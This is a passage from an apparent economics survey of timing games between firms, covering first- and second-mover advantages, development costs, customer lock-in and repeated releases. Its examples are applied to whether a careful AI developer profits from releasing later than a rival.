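| 4.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 4.76 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 5.53 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7.11 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When development is free, the lower of the two curves $L$ and $F$ peaks at 7.11, where they meet. At $\lambda=0.1$ the lower curve peaks at 4.76, before the two meet at 5.53. At 4.76 the follower is still better off than the leader, so neither firm wants to overtake the other, and the leader can't do better by choosing another date.

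Suppose the leader's profit peaks at 6 in year 2, dips, and then climbs until it meets the follower curve in year 8. If the curves meet at 5, the first entry comes in year 2 and the other firm earns more than the leader. If they meet at 7, the designated leader prefers to wait until year 8, so both firms try to enter then and earn 7 each. Smirnov and Wait draw the borderline case, in which the peak and the meeting point are equally high. The first entry then comes at the earlier date because they assume that an indifferent firm moves sooner.

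The method depends on the condition that $F$ never rises. This is reasonable when quality improves with time, because a leader that enters later brings a better product, which is harder to beat, and the follower's own sales also begin later. Because $F$ never rises, a leader curve that keeps setting new highs can intersect it at only one height, so there is no later intersection that both firms would prefer.

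Smirnov and Wait show how the method fails without it. Two people each own an asset whose price is rising, and the first sale lowers the price the other owner will get. The payoffs from selling first and selling second both rise over time, and the two curves cross at three dates. Each crossing is an equilibrium, and both owners would prefer the last one. The lower of the two payoffs is highest on the final day, but that day is not an equilibrium because selling first then pays more than selling second, so each owner would sell a little earlier. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026) later worked out, in *General timing games with multiple players*, when a race or a second-mover advantage arises among many unequal players.

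### Better products and cheaper production

Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube applied the method to product innovation, where waiting improves what a firm sells, as in the models so far, and to process innovation, where waiting makes the same product cheaper to produce. For product innovation, they again found that the follower earns more only when development costs are high. For process innovation, they found a waiting game with a second-mover advantage at any development cost. The second mover's advantage grew with development costs in both cases.

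In AI, process innovation would mean running a system of the same ability more cheaply. A developer that delays to make its system safer or more capable is improving the product, so the less favourable of these two results applies, the one that requires development to be expensive.

The result for process innovation also depends on customers being willing to switch firms. Smirnov and Wait adapted the example so that the first firm's market share, which is half if both enter together, grows the longer it has sold alone. With zero development costs, the original model gives a waiting game, but their version gives a race with equal profits.

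### A model in which the early, weaker product earns more

Lambertini and Tedeschi assume the same kind of buyers and also include development costs, but they reach a very different conclusion about who profits. In their model, the first entrant can sell the weaker product and still earn more than the firm that later beats it on quality. They argue that the years of monopoly and lower development costs can more than make up for the first entrant's poor position afterwards.

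Their model differs from the previous one in three ways:

- One particular firm has invented the product, and only that firm can enter first.
- The other firm starts development on the day the leader enters. Imitating costs as much as inventing, so a follower that wants quality $y$ needs $y$ years from that day.
- Development costs a fixed amount $c$ a year, however good the product already is.

The follower can also enter with a worse product than the leader's, which takes less time to develop. When the follower arrives, the leader can lower its own quality but cannot raise it. Lambertini and Tedeschi show that the leader keeps its quality unchanged.

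The outcome depends on a single number,

$$\delta=\frac{\rho\,c}{b^2},$$

where $b$ is again the most that any buyer will pay for a point of quality. A high $\delta$ means that firms are impatient, that development is expensive or that buyers care little about quality. Lambertini and Tedeschi solve the model numerically and report that the first entrant takes the high-quality position when $\delta$ is below about 0.0203 and the low-quality position when it is above. Their explanation is that a patient firm with cheap development will wait for a better product, while an impatient one will not. In the low-quality case, the leader's product is about 57 percent as good as the follower's.

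Just below $\delta=0.0625$ there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which neither firm randomizes. The leader chooses its quality expecting the follower to develop a better product. But the follower can hardly cover the cost of doing that, and would rather enter with a very poor product, worse than the leader's.

### An error in the low-cost case

The 0.0203 threshold fails a check of the follower's choice. With $\delta=0.01$, $b=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, $c$ is 0.1 a year. In Lambertini and Tedeschi's solution, the leader enters at a quality of 10.8 and the follower at 4.0. Measured from the leader's launch, the follower earns 0.10, but it would earn 0.33 if it instead worked for 19.1 years and entered with the better product.

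The numbers in the paper's appendix show where the mistake comes from. Testing whether the follower would prefer to go above the leader requires the follower's best quality given the leader's. The listed ratios instead put both the leader and the follower at quality 10.8, when the leader's quality is much lower. The paper therefore compares the low-quality option with the wrong alternative.

A leader could still force its rival into the low-quality position by developing for much longer, to a quality of about 18 or 19. At this development cost, it would earn 0.57 that way, compared with 0.74 if it entered at a quality of about 11 and let the follower overtake it. The first entrant therefore does better with the weaker product here too, and this does not require $\delta$ to exceed 0.0203.

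This correction strengthens the conclusion that Lambertini and Tedeschi cared about most, and it agrees with their later work. In *Would You Like to Enter First with a Low-Quality Good?* (2007), they used a simpler two-period model and found only one equilibrium, in which the first entrant sells the lower quality and earns more. They also proved that this order of entry is best for society.

### Parallel and sequential development

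So the late, better product is the more profitable one in only one of the two models, although they have nearly the same buyers and both include development spending. Lambertini and Tedeschi attribute their difference from the 1995 model to the shape of the cost function. That cannot be the main reason, because the follower's disadvantage mostly disappears if we keep their cost function and change only who may enter first and when the follower starts work.

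The next table does this for $\delta=0.03$, with $b=1$, $\rho=0.1$ and a development cost of 0.3 a year. All profits are measured from the first day of the game.

| Who can enter first | When the follower starts development | First entry | Second entry | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm | First day | Year 6.3 | Year 14.0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One firm only | First day | Year 7.5 | Year 15.2 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
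| One firm only | Leader's launch | Year 10.2 | Year 28.1 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

If both firms develop from the first day and either may enter first, they race to enter and earn equal profits. If only one firm may enter first, it can wait about another year. This reduces the follower's profit by almost a fifth and raises the leader's very little.

The late start does far more damage. The follower now needs 17.9 years after the leader's launch to build its better product, and the leader has the market to itself until then. Since the leader knows that nobody is close behind, it can also take longer over its own product. Some of the follower's loss comes from discounting, because it does nothing until year 10.2, but even measured from that date its profit is only 0.19.

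The late start also explains why costs have different effects in the two models. In Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube's game, the follower has already done part of its work when the leader launches, and it spends less time on the rest when costs are higher. In Lambertini and Tedeschi's game, the follower has to build the whole product after the launch, and its profit from that falls toward zero as $\delta$ approaches 0.0625.

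Lambertini and Tedeschi justify the late start by assuming that nobody else knows the product is possible until the first firm launches it. That assumption fits a new kind of product that rivals had not thought of, but it doesn't fit two firms that are already working on the same thing and differ only in when they think it is ready. Lambertini and Tedeschi also assume that imitation is expensive, and they cite surveys of industrial firms in support.

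Most competition between leading AI developers looks more like the parallel case. A company that holds back a finished model for more testing already has a model when a rival launches, and it can keep improving that model while it waits. The sequential case is closer to that of a developer that stays out of a line of work, perhaps because it considers the work dangerous, and enters only after a competitor has shown that there is a market. A careful developer that delays only the release keeps its chance of being the follower that earns more, but if it delays the research as well, the table suggests that it will lose most of its profit.

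Neither model lets the follower learn anything from the leader's launch. Lukach, Kort and Plasmans (2007), in *Strategic R&D with Knowledge Spillovers and Endogenous Time to Complete*, studied a case where the follower can learn from the leader. Two firms start at the same time on projects that will lower their production costs, and each decides how fast to work. Working faster costs more. When the first firm finishes, the second can study the result and gets a fixed fraction of the knowledge it needs for free. Both end up with equally good technology, so the follower gains from waiting only because its project becomes cheaper.

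Lukach and colleagues found that a race is more likely when this fraction is small, while a large fraction makes a war of attrition more likely, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will move first. An AI launch could have a similar effect if it reveals which methods work or where a system fails. The follower would then have less left to discover, so the launch would speed up its work as well as start it. But both firms can anticipate this, and if each is counting on learning from the other, it is no longer clear which will go first.

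## Which firm waits, and when both rush or both stall

In the previous section's market, with a development cost of $\lambda=0.1$, one firm enters at a quality of 4.76 and earns 0.30, while the other waits and earns 0.36. Both firms would rather wait, but if they are identical, either one can be the one that waits in equilibrium. Steg and Thijssen (2018), in *Quick or Persistent?*, describe the choice of roles as a commitment problem that such equilibria don't resolve. A careful developer that hopes to enter second therefore needs a reason why its rival would go first, and economists have looked for one in the differences between firms.

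### An incumbent with profits to lose

Dutta and colleagues started from an older idea, that a firm already in a market is slow to innovate because a new product takes sales from its old one. In their version, an incumbent earns $\pi$ a year from an existing product until either firm launches the new technology. The other firm, a newcomer, earns nothing before it enters. The incumbent's two curves are

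$$L_1(x)=(1-e^{-\rho x})\,\pi+L(x),\qquad F_1(x)=(1-e^{-\rho x})\,\pi+F(x).$$

The old product adds the same amount to both curves, so they still cross at 5.53. But the incumbent's best date for leading is later, because launching would end its income from the old product. With $\pi=0.1$, the incumbent would lead at about 5.1, while the newcomer would still lead at 4.76.

The newcomer goes first if the incumbent's existing profits, $\pi$, are large enough. In this example, the critical level is about 0.19 a year, roughly a sixth of what the leader would earn as a monopolist with the new product. Above that level, if the newcomer passed up its best date for leading, 4.76, the incumbent would enter so late that following would be worth less than the 0.30 the newcomer had given up. The newcomer can foresee this, so it leads on that date.

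Below the critical level, Dutta and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the incumbent enters first even though it would prefer to enter later. In a market where both firms rush, existing profits make no difference, and both still try to enter where the curves cross.

### What a missed launch date reveals

The argument for small $\pi$ uses forward induction. In backward induction, players consider only what is still to come. In forward induction, they also ask why a rival acted as it did, and assume it had a good reason. With $\pi=0.1$, the argument goes as follows:

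1. Suppose both firms expect the newcomer to lead at 4.76 and earn 0.30.
2. The date arrives and the newcomer stays out.
3. The game can now continue in two ways. The newcomer may lead after all, slightly late, and earn a little less than 0.30. Or the incumbent may lead at 5.1, in which case the newcomer earns 0.33 as the follower.
4. The newcomer gains from staying out only if the incumbent leads, so the incumbent concludes that the newcomer means to follow.
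5. The incumbent then does best to lead at 5.1. The newcomer can foresee all of this, so it never leads at 4.76.

The incumbent can't send the same signal before time 5.1. It would stay out until then in any case, so its rival learns nothing from its absence.

Dutta and colleagues take the formal test from Eric van Damme. An equilibrium fails if a player can deviate from it to a point where exactly one continuation leaves that player better off and every other leaves it worse off. The equilibrium in which the newcomer leads fails this test.

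However, the equilibrium they keep also seems to fail. At time 5.1, the incumbent can also stay out. It then earns a little less if it ends up leading slightly late, but more if the newcomer leads and it follows. By the same reasoning, the newcomer should conclude that the incumbent means to follow. Dutta and colleagues consider only the signals the incumbent might send before the newcomer's date, so their argument shows that the newcomer gets the first chance to signal, but not that the incumbent has to give in.

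Without the test, both equilibria are subgame perfect, so the model doesn't determine which firm enters first. The argument also requires the incumbent to treat a missed date as deliberate, but real launches are often late because the product isn't ready.

The result for large existing profits doesn't require such a test, so it is the more reliable of the two. An AI company that earns a lot from its current models could have this reason to wait if any new model, its own or a rival's, would make them obsolete. The reason would have nothing to do with safety, and a careful developer with little revenue would not share it.

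### Better access to customers

Dutta and colleagues also consider a firm that knows the customers better because it sells related products. They show that if this advantage raises the firm's profits even slightly more while it is a monopolist than once both firms are selling, that firm enters first in the only equilibrium.

Suppose the better-placed firm would earn 5 percent more than its rival during a monopoly and the same afterwards. It prefers leading to following from date 5.30 onwards, while its rival prefers leading only from 5.53. The better-placed firm is certain to enter at 5.30, so its rival is better off waiting just before that date. Working backwards, the better-placed firm concludes that its rival will never go first. Its own profit from leading peaks at about 4.8, so it enters then. It earns 0.32 and the follower earns 0.35.

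As the leader's advantage grows, its earnings catch up with the other firm's. In this example, the two firms earn the same when the advantage is about 13 percent, and above that the leader earns more.

This argument uses only backward induction, so it is more reliable than the one about small existing profits. Schmidt, Streekstra and a co-author (2024) found a similar pattern in a model of elections where each candidate would rather announce a policy second. The model often has a single equilibrium, in which the stronger candidate announces first.

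The weaker firm gets the more profitable role because leading is worth less to it. The same reasoning should apply to a developer that expects to lose more than its rival from releasing an unfinished system, perhaps through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. If the rival knows this, it can't expect the careful developer to lead, so its best choice is to lead.

The order of entry is less predictable with more than two firms. When two unequal firms race to enter, the more efficient one goes first, but *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) gives a three-firm example in which this order is reversed.

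### Rushing even though following always pays more

In the models so far, a rush has required a date from which leading pays more than following. Smirnov and Wait (2021), in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage*, showed that unequal firms can rush even when each would earn more as the follower at every date. One of them enters early because it fears what its rival will do next.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms can enter in spring, summer or autumn, and neither earns anything if both stay out. The table has a column for each season, which gives the payoffs if the first entry comes then.

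| | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, if it leads | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Firm A, if it follows | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Firm B, if it leads | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Firm B, if it follows | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In autumn, B would lose money by leading, so A leads and earns 5, and B earns 2. In summer, B can foresee that waiting will earn it 2, while leading immediately would earn it 4, so it leads and leaves A with 2. In spring, A can foresee that it will earn 2 if it waits, so it enters immediately and earns 3, and B earns 1. Both would earn more if A entered in autumn (5 for A and 2 for B), but B can't credibly promise to stay out in summer.

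Such a rush is possible only if a follower's profit sometimes rises when the first entry comes later, as A's does here between summer and autumn. Suppose it never rose. A hopes to earn 5 by leading in autumn and would earn even more by following then. Following at any earlier date would earn A at least as much as following in autumn, so A would have nothing to fear from B entering early.

This kind of rush can't happen in the quality models of the last two sections, because the follower's profit in them only falls as the first entry gets later. It could still happen in a fast-growing market, or in one where a rival's strength rises and falls with each generation of products. In the working paper of the same title, Smirnov and Wait (2020) connected their result to products that firms launch too soon. They also found that the first entry can come immediately in a continuous version of the centipede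 game, a game in which two players take turns either taking a growing prize or passing.

Unequal firms can enter too early for another reason, even if the follower's profit never rises. In *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (2018), Smirnov and Wait describe a firm that wants to wait for a better technology but expects its rival to enter first. To block the rival, it enters even earlier with the older technology. This requires payoffs with several peaks and at least one firm that sometimes prefers to lead.

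They also considered policies that make leading more profitable, such as a subsidy. Such a policy can bring the first entry forward whether or not the firms are identical, but it can delay that entry only if they differ. A penalty for early release makes leading less profitable, so its effect on developers that differ would be just as hard to predict.

### When neither firm gives way

Identical firms have no difference to settle who leads, so they may end up in a war of attrition. Economists usually model this with a mixed strategy, in which each firm enters at a random time. A firm is willing to randomize only if entering now and waiting a little longer are worth the same to it. Waiting costs it the fall in its profit from leading, but there is some chance that the rival will enter in the meantime and make it the follower. The two balance when each firm's chance of entering, per year, is

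$$h(x)=\frac{-L'(x)}{F(x)-L(x)}.$$

In the example with $\lambda=0.1$ and no incumbent, the firms start to randomize at 4.76. The numerator of the fraction is small at first because the leader's profit curve is almost flat near its peak. Both firms would rush at 5.53, and there is a better than even chance that neither has entered a month before then. Each firm's expected profit is only 0.30, the same as the leader's in the equilibrium with settled roles. The follower's extra profit disappears because each firm expects to lose as much by holding out as it expects to gain.

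### When the second entry is cheaper and demand is uncertain

Firms seldom know how large a new market will become. Dai, Jiang and Wang studied a waiting game with uncertain demand in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-Mover Advantage* (2022), revised as *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (2023). In their model, the market's total yearly profit $X$ rises and falls at random around a growing trend. The leader pays $K_L$ to enter and collects all of $X$ until the follower pays $K_F$ and takes half. The products are equally good, so the follower's only advantage is a lower entry cost, which could come from learning from the leader's mistakes.

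The outcome depends on how much more the leader pays, the ratio $K_L/K_F$, and on how valuable it is for a firm to keep its options open. Their main example uses a discount rate of 4 percent, expected growth of 2 percent a year, volatility of 10 percent a year and $K_F=0.5$. If the leader pays no more than the follower, the firms wait until the market is large enough and then rush. With a ratio between 1.19 and 1.30, there are five regions. These are the regions for a ratio of 1.28:

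| Total market profit per year | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.027 | Both wait for the market to grow. |
| 0.027 to 0.036 | Both rush. One gets in, and the other waits until market profit reaches 0.0485. |
| 0.036 to 0.041 | Each enters at a random time. The leader still gets a period of monopoly. |
| 0.041 to 0.064 | Both wait, each hoping that the other will pay the higher cost. |
| Above 0.064 | Each enters at a random time, and the other follows immediately. |

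The firms may enter at a market profit of 0.04 but not at 0.05, even though the market is larger at 0.05. At 0.05, the follower would enter immediately, so the leader would have no monopoly to make up for its higher cost, and half of the market is not yet worth that cost. At 0.04, the leader could expect to have the market to itself for a while.

The three upper regions in the table, and the second-mover advantage, affect the first entry only if the market is already large when the technology arrives. Market profit moves without jumps in this model, so a market that starts small reaches 0.027 before any of those regions. The firms rush to enter at that level, whereas a lone firm facing the leader's cost would wait for 0.031.

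For a waiting game to develop in a market that starts small, the ratio has to exceed 1.30, which means the second entry must cost at least 23 percent less than the first. The rush region then disappears, and following is better at every level of demand. Above 1.49, only two regions remain. The firms wait until market profit is twice what a lone firm would require, and from then on each enters at random, with a yearly chance of

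$$\frac{X/2-\rho K_L}{K_L-K_F}.$$

The numerator of this fraction is the income a firm gives up by waiting, which is half the market's profit minus the interest on the entry cost. The denominator is what the firm saves by going second.

The delays can be very long. With a ratio of 1.6, a leader that knew its role would enter as soon as market profit reached 0.0776. When the roles are unsettled and market profit is 0.08, there is a 4.2 percent chance that either firm enters within a year and an 18.7 percent chance within four years. Even when market profit is 1, which exceeds the leader's entry cost of 0.8, there is a 4.5 percent chance that neither firm has entered after a year.

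Before the market is large enough for a lone firm to enter, the two firms together are worth 39 percent less than they would be if they cooperated. If they know in advance who will lead, and the leader's cost is twice the follower's, the loss is 27.7 percent. As in the quality model, a firm that randomizes expects to earn only what the leader earns when roles are settled. A firm can therefore keep a second-mover advantage only if both firms know who will lead.

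Dai and colleagues count these delays as pure waste because nothing improves while the firms wait. If AI developers used the time to test their systems, a stalemate could improve safety even if it reduced their profits.

### How a waiting game can end in a rush

In *Strategic investment with positive externalities* (2023), Steg and Thijssen allow the value of leading and the value of following to change separately. In one of their applications, two firms sell the same product and compete away all their profit. Either firm, but not both, can pay to replace its product with a new one. The firm that switches then has a monopoly in the new product, and the other has a monopoly in the old one. If the new market looks better, both firms want to switch first, and if the old one looks better, each wants the other to switch.

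Steg and Thijssen simulated this game 5,000 times, with leading initially worth 50 and following 150, before costs. The firms held out at least once in every run, but 88 percent of runs ended in a rush and 12 percent ended with one firm giving way. This split depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The value of leading grew by 8 percent a year on average and the value of following by 5 percent, so leading tended to catch up. Even so, a large second-mover advantage at the start did not prevent a rush later.

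The possibility of a later rush also makes firms enter sooner while following is still the better role. A firm with no rival would wait until leading was worth about 142. A firm with a rival has to consider that both markets could decline, the old one more than the new. Leading would then become the better role while it was worth little, and both firms would rush to enter on poor terms. To avoid this, the firm that expects to lead enters before the value of leading reaches 142.

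This danger disappears when a single source of uncertainty drives the value of both roles. Steg and Thijssen show that the threat of a later rush then no longer makes the firms enter sooner. AI developers probably face separate risks in the two roles, since demand for a new kind of product can fall while demand for existing ones holds up, or the other way round.

### What a firm needs to secure the later role

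Steg and Thijssen observe that when the roles are settled in advance, the firm that commits not to move first unless a rush begins gets the higher payoff. Its rival then has no reason to wait for it to move first, and leads on the date that is best for the rival.

Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, compared games in which product quality rises over time and both firms, neither firm or only one firm can commit to an entry date. One firm entered after the other in all three cases, so staggered launches don't require commitment. Commitment is useful in these games because it can determine which firm enters second.

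A firm can't convince its rival that it will wait just by announcing it, because the rival will consider what the firm would do if nobody entered. The rival has to know of some reason why the firm would lose more by entering first than the rival would. For example, the firm might have large existing profits that a new product would destroy, or weaker access to customers. A careful developer could create such a reason by publishing a release standard that would be damaging to break, for example because customers or regulators had come to rely on it.

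In the example with $\lambda=0.1$, a firm that holds out from 4.76 to 5.53 and then leads anyway loses less than 2 percent of its profit, so even a small penalty for breaking the standard by leading early would make it prefer to wait. But the rival loses just as little by holding out. If both developers adopt such a standard at the same time, each is again waiting for the other.

A firm should also check that following is the better role before it gives up the option of leading. Following is not the better role when development is free, because the follower of an unhurried leader earns 0.46, less than the 0.57 that each firm earns when both rush.

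## Customer lock-in and repeated releases

The models so far assume that customers move to the later product as soon as it is the better deal, and that each firm releases one product and never changes it. Both assumptions help the firm that waits. In practice, customers may stay with a product they are used to, and the first firm may improve its product while its rival is still developing one.

### Switching costs that grow with use

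Smirnov and Wait add a switching cost to the market in which buyers can refuse to buy. Tastes run from 0 to 1, development is free, and a product's quality is the square of its entry date. A customer who has used the first product for a time $\tau$ switches to the second only if it is better value by at least $E=\tau^2/2$, so doubling the time with the first product quadruples the advantage the second one needs. Any customer who switches does so on the day the second product appears.

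Let the leader's quality be $x$, the follower's $y$ and the gap $g=y-x$. The leader earns $x/4$ a year while it is alone. Once both firms are selling, the yearly profits of the leader and the follower are

$$R_1=\frac{xy\,(g+E)^2}{(4y-x)^2\,g},\qquad R_2=\frac{\big(2yg-(2y-x)E\big)^2}{(4y-x)^2\,g}.$$

A higher switching cost raises the leader's payoff and lowers the follower's. Smirnov and Wait find that the two payoff curves cross once, and that both firms try to enter at the time where the curves cross and earn the same payoff.

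The switching cost does not cause this rush, as setting $E$ to zero in the formulas confirms. Development is free in the example, and Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube had already found a race with equal profits when development is cheap and customers switch freely. The table assumes that the market never ends and uses the example's discount rate of 1, so one unit of time is ten years if firms discount at 10 percent a year.

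| | Customers switch freely | Switching cost grows with use |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first entry | 1.62 | 1.40 |
| Quality of first product | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Date of second entry | 2.71 | 2.27 |
| Quality of second product | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Each firm's lifetime profit | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The firms rush with or without lock-in, but lock-in makes them release earlier and makes both products worse. The quality of the second product falls by about 30 percent, because its maker hurries to release it before customers are locked in to the first. Lock-in also lowers both firms' profits by 13 percent. The leader gains nothing overall from its locked-in customers, because competing to be first costs it more profit than they bring in.

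Lock-in can also make the follower's profit rise as the leader enters later, whereas without the switching cost it always falls. In this example, the follower earns 0.069 if the leader enters at date 0.5 and 0.085 if the leader enters at date 1.1. Quality improves slowly at first, so the follower of a very early leader needs longer to build a worthwhile lead, and customers grow more attached in the meantime. As a result, unequal firms might rush even if each would rather follow.

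### How much lock-in a waiting firm can survive

When development was free, the second mover had no advantage that lock-in could remove. In the 1995 example the second mover does have an advantage, at least if every buyer has to buy something. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the 1995 paper.

Suppose customers' tastes run from 0 to 1, and with probability $q$ the first entrant keeps the whole market permanently. Otherwise customers move freely between the firms, as before. The firms learn which case holds only when the second product goes on sale.

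The follower still waits $1/\rho$ years, because the risk cuts its expected profit by the same fraction whatever date it chooses. Its profit is now $1-q$ times what it was. The leader has a chance $q$ of continuing as a monopolist after the follower arrives. The condition for a maturation equilibrium was that $C\ge A/\rho$, and with these changes it becomes

$$\frac49\,(1-q)\ \ge\ \frac{e-1+q}{4},\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ \le\ \frac{16-9(e-1)}{25}\approx0.021.$$

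A 1-in-45 chance of total lock-in is therefore enough to cause a rush instead of a wait. The same limit applies if a fraction $q$ of customers of every kind is certain to stay and the leader can charge them a separate price.

The limit is so low partly because the follower in that example was only 3.5 percent ahead to begin with. The limit is higher when development is costly. In the market where buyers can refuse, with $\rho=0.1$, waiting remains advantageous up to a $q$ of about 5.5 percent when the development cost $\lambda$ is 0.1, and up to about 14 percent when it is 0.2. Even at the higher cost, a careful developer could expect to earn more by coming second only if at least 86 percent of customers were free to leave its rival.

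### When the early product keeps improving

In their 1995 analysis, Dutta and colleagues allow a product to keep improving after launch, as long as it improves more slowly than one still in the laboratory. The follower's lead in quality therefore still grows the longer it waits.

That proviso keeps the theory intact, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will wait. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a product in the laboratory improves by one point a year and a product on sale by $\mu$ points. In the 1995 example with tastes from 0 to 1, the follower still waits $1/\rho$ years, but its lead is only $(1-\mu)/\rho$, and its income shrinks in proportion. The upgrades also add to the leader's income as a monopolist. They add the same amount whatever quality it starts from, so this part drops out of the condition, as $B$ did. What remains is

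$$(1-\mu)\,C\ge\frac{A}{\rho},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu\le1-\frac{9(e-1)}{16}\approx0.033.$$

If the early product improves at even a twentieth of the laboratory's pace, both firms rush. An AI developer can update a system after releasing it, and user reports may reveal faults it would have missed in the laboratory. If that makes the released system improve as fast as an unreleased one, a rival gains no lead by waiting.

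The early firm might also copy the later product once it is on sale. Even if copying were free, it would still choose to sell the weaker product. When buyers can choose to buy neither product, the maker of the weaker one earns the most when that product has four sevenths (about 57 percent) of the better one's quality. Above that level, the maker loses more to price competition than it gains from the extra quality.

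The follower may still lose its profit advantage. With $\lambda=0.1$ and no copying, a leader that enters at quality 4.76 has the market to itself until its rival arrives at 10.2. When copying is possible, the follower enters at 8.3 instead, because a product any further ahead would provoke copying. This shortens the leader's monopoly, so the leader would rather enter later with a better product. But before it reaches its new best date, leading becomes more profitable than following. Both firms therefore try to enter at 6.0, the loser follows at 10.5, and each earns 0.25. Without copying, they would have earned 0.30 and 0.36. The firms also race to enter first at $\lambda=0.2$, but at $\lambda=0.5$ one firm still waits and earns three times as much as the other.

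### When one firm stops innovating

Copying and steady improvement are limited forms of competition because no firm decides how much to spend on the next version. *Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition* (Baron, 2020) studies two firms that make this decision repeatedly over an infinite number of periods. In each period, each firm can pay for an attempt to improve its product, which may fail. The firms then compete on price in a vertically differentiated market.

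Baron finds three types of Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's plan depends only on the current situation, such as the two qualities, and is the best reply to the other's plan in every situation.

In a running-coasting equilibrium, one firm keeps innovating and the other stops. The widening gap softens price competition, so the firm that stopped benefits without paying for the innovation. It can even earn more than the innovator. With the duopoly profits from the 1995 example, tastes from 0 to 1 and a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra point of lead adds 4.44 to the better firm's lifetime profit and 1.11 to the weaker firm's. If the point costs 4 to develop, the better firm still gains 0.44, but its rival gains 1.11 without spending anything. Two firms that started level would both prefer to coast, so they would again have to settle who goes first.

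Baron adds that the coasting firm can have the larger market share. This doesn't happen when tastes are evenly spread and production is free, because the better product then always sells more.

In a leapfrog equilibrium, the trailing firm tries to jump into the lead. Its incentive is strongest when it is only a little behind and the jump is large. In the same market, if a breakthrough is worth five points, a firm that is one point behind would move four points ahead, and its yearly profit would rise from 0.11 to 1.78. A firm that is four points behind would end up one point ahead and earn 0.44 a year, the same as before. In Baron's model, a trailing firm never innovates just to narrow the gap, so a former leader that has been overtaken has no reason to respond if a success would still leave it behind.

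In the remaining type, both firms innovate. If both succeed, the gap between them stays the same and neither gains from what it spent. Baron finds that such races occur only when the opportunities for innovation are very attractive.

Baron's motivating example is Intel and AMD, which together had 95 percent of the market for personal-computer processors. Intel usually had the faster chips. AMD's chief executive, Jerry Sanders, was committed to racing Intel, and AMD spent more than twice as large a share of its sales on innovation as Intel did. AMD's profit was flat for most of the period. Baron suggests that both companies may have done better if AMD had coasted at the lower end of the market.

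In the 1995 model, the firm that kept working on quality could earn more. The running-coasting equilibrium can reverse this result, because that firm pays for the widening quality gap while its rival with the weaker product earns more. If customers value safety as a form of quality, the careful developer would keep paying to improve its product while the rushed developer coasts. The careful developer would still stay in business, because it innovates only when that raises its own profit.

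### Holding back finished improvements

A firm can also finish an improvement and keep it for later. One economic model of repeated releases treats research and release as separate decisions. Every four months, each of two firms decides whether to release a new version with its stockpiled improvements, and then how much to spend on research. The cost of releasing varies at random, so one reason to hold back is to wait until it is cheaper. Each firm can see the other's stockpile. Everyone buys one of the two products, and buyers care about quality but also personally prefer one firm or the other.

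How long firms hold back depends on the strength of those personal preferences.

- **Weak preferences:** a small lead in quality wins most of the market, so both firms spend heavily and release quickly. A large enough stockpile can make the rival give up before anything is released. If the products on sale are equally good but one firm has six improvements in stock and the other has two, the second firm stops its research. After ten years, the average lead is about 16 points, out of a maximum of 20.
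- **Moderate preferences:** the firms sometimes settle into a truce. Suppose their products are equal and one firm has three improvements in stock and the other has one. The firm with one nearly stops its research, and the firm with three slows its own and waits for a cheap time to release. If the weaker firm completes another improvement, the stronger one speeds up both research and release. This threat keeps the truce going. The average lead after ten years is about 10 points.
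- **Strong preferences:** the model has several equilibria. In some of them, a firm that falls well behind in the stockpile fights back with heavy research spending. In one such equilibrium, the average lead after ten years is only 1.4 points.

The truce depends on stockpiling, and never occurs in a version of the model where every improvement goes on sale immediately. For AI, this would mean that only the developer already ahead could hold back a finished system for testing, and its rival would have to know about that system. If customers see competing systems as close substitutes, the model instead predicts quick releases.

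Making releases more expensive doesn't always slow them down. A higher cost makes each release less profitable, but it also makes catching up harder, so a lead is more secure and more worth competing for. In the market with moderate preferences, firms may release more often as the cost rises, until it is high enough to discourage them. A safety test required before every release would raise this cost for both firms and could in principle have the same effect.

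### Why a successful firm may be late with its next product

An incumbent's fear of losing sales of its current product can also slow its research on the next one. *Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that sell an established product and build up knowledge for a new one, which will sell alongside it. For the same spending, a firm that knows more is more likely to innovate. But if that firm also has a large share of the old market, it spends so little on research that its rival is more likely to innovate first. The firm that knows more outspends its rival only if its share of the old market is substantially smaller than the rival's.

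Dawid and colleagues give tablet computers as an example. When Apple and Samsung introduced theirs in 2010, they had 3.4 and 2.8 percent of the laptop market. Hewlett-Packard and Dell, with 18 and 12 percent, entered the tablet market in 2013, though Hewlett-Packard had made a short, unsuccessful attempt in 2010.

In the model, a firm also cuts its research spending as soon as its rival launches, because it can no longer be the new product's only seller. An early entrant with large sales may therefore leave the next product to a rival even though it could develop one itself. But a follower that takes most of the market with a better product then has the same reason to be slow, and the firm it overtook may be first with the next generation.

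## Timing models in which the early product may be unsafe

In the models so far, waiting is profitable because buyers will pay more for a better product. A safer product earns a higher price only if the unsafe version would hurt the buyer. A company may pay more for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes in its accounts, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less useful to a stranger planning a cyberattack. A developer that delays to prevent the attack bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

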